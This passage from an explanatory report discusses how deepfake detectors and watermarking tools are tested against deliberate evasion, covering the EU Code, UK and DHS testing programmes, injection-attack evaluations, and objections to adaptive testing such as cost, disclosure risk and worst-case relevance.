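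Signatories must check that their marks and reading tools survive ordinary processing, such as compression, cropping, screenshots and re-recording. They must also test them against deliberate attempts to remove, copy or modify a mark, before release and regularly afterwards. But they decide which attacks count as plausible, and they can rely on their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Using outside experts to attack the system is optional. For a forensic detector, signatories promise only their best efforts to match the state of the art.

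The UK is developing a framework for evaluating detection tools, according to the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*. The tests cover sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation, and the government expects the results to set new standards for industry. These are kinds of harm, so a test could cover all three without including an attacker who adapts to the tools.

The US Department of Homeland Security runs a series of tests for products that check identity remotely. According to Biometric Update's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, the department is adding a deepfake category and planned to start collecting examples of real attacks from outside organisations in November 2026. It hadn't published the technical rules for the new category when it announced the programme.

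Singal (2026), in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, describes plans to repeat the tests about twice a year. In an earlier round, the median detection rate against the most successful type of attack was 53%. Reporting the most successful type is a step towards worst-case counting, although attackers who can choose a different type for each attempt may do better still. Real attack examples are also more relevant than a laboratory's guesses, but once collected they are a fixed set.

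A European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection attacks, in which someone feeds a fake video into an identity check instead of showing their face to the camera. Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* describes a test in which a laboratory made 900 attempts of ten kinds on one product, and none succeeded. The product wrongly rejected two of 300 legitimate users. If the laboratory divided the attempts evenly, it made 90 of each kind, so a true success rate of up to about 3% for any one kind is still plausible. The number of attempts also doesn't show whether the laboratory changed its methods after studying the product.

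Neither NIST nor the EU Code requires adaptive tests of forensic detectors. A buyer who wants one has to put it in the contract.

### Objections to adaptive testing

One objection is the amount of work, since five kinds of alteration, three treatments, four budgets and separate runs for fakes and real files make 120 combinations. Testers can save work by starting with a prepared set, because failing it is enough to refute a claim of robustness. A platform that needs to know how its detector fares against less capable attackers has to test more of the combinations.

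Much of the work of re-testing also comes from missing code. Carlini and colleagues report that in the 2018 re-test of nine defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating them. Designers who publish their code and trained networks remove most of that work. In 2019, only about one paper re-tested earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones, so designers can't count on someone else to find their mistakes.

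Publishing attacks can also help offenders, but the risk depends on what the researchers release. An attacked image from a public test set does little to help someone disguise a different picture. A single noise pattern that works on many images is more dangerous, because anyone can add it to a new picture. Mavali and colleagues informed Hive before publishing their results and released their code. Researchers who find a vulnerability in a deployed product could publish the success rates and test conditions first, and hold back reusable noise patterns until the company has had time to respond. Keeping the test secret would mainly mislead buyers, since the standard attack methods are already public.

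The third objection is that the worst case may never occur. Carlini and colleagues partly agree, writing that if attacks are very unlikely and errors on attacked files do little harm, any loss of accuracy on unattacked files may be unacceptable. That is a reason not to harden a detector when doing so makes it less accurate on ordinary files, but measuring its weakness doesn't lower its accuracy.

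The measurement also helps a platform decide what to fix first. In the example of one million uploads, moderate processing makes the detector miss 1,120 of the 5,970 fakes it would otherwise catch. If every altered fake evades the detector, attackers have to alter about 19% of the fakes to cause as many misses. A platform that expects fewer attacks than that should first improve its detector on compressed files, although its records won't show which missed fakes attackers had altered.
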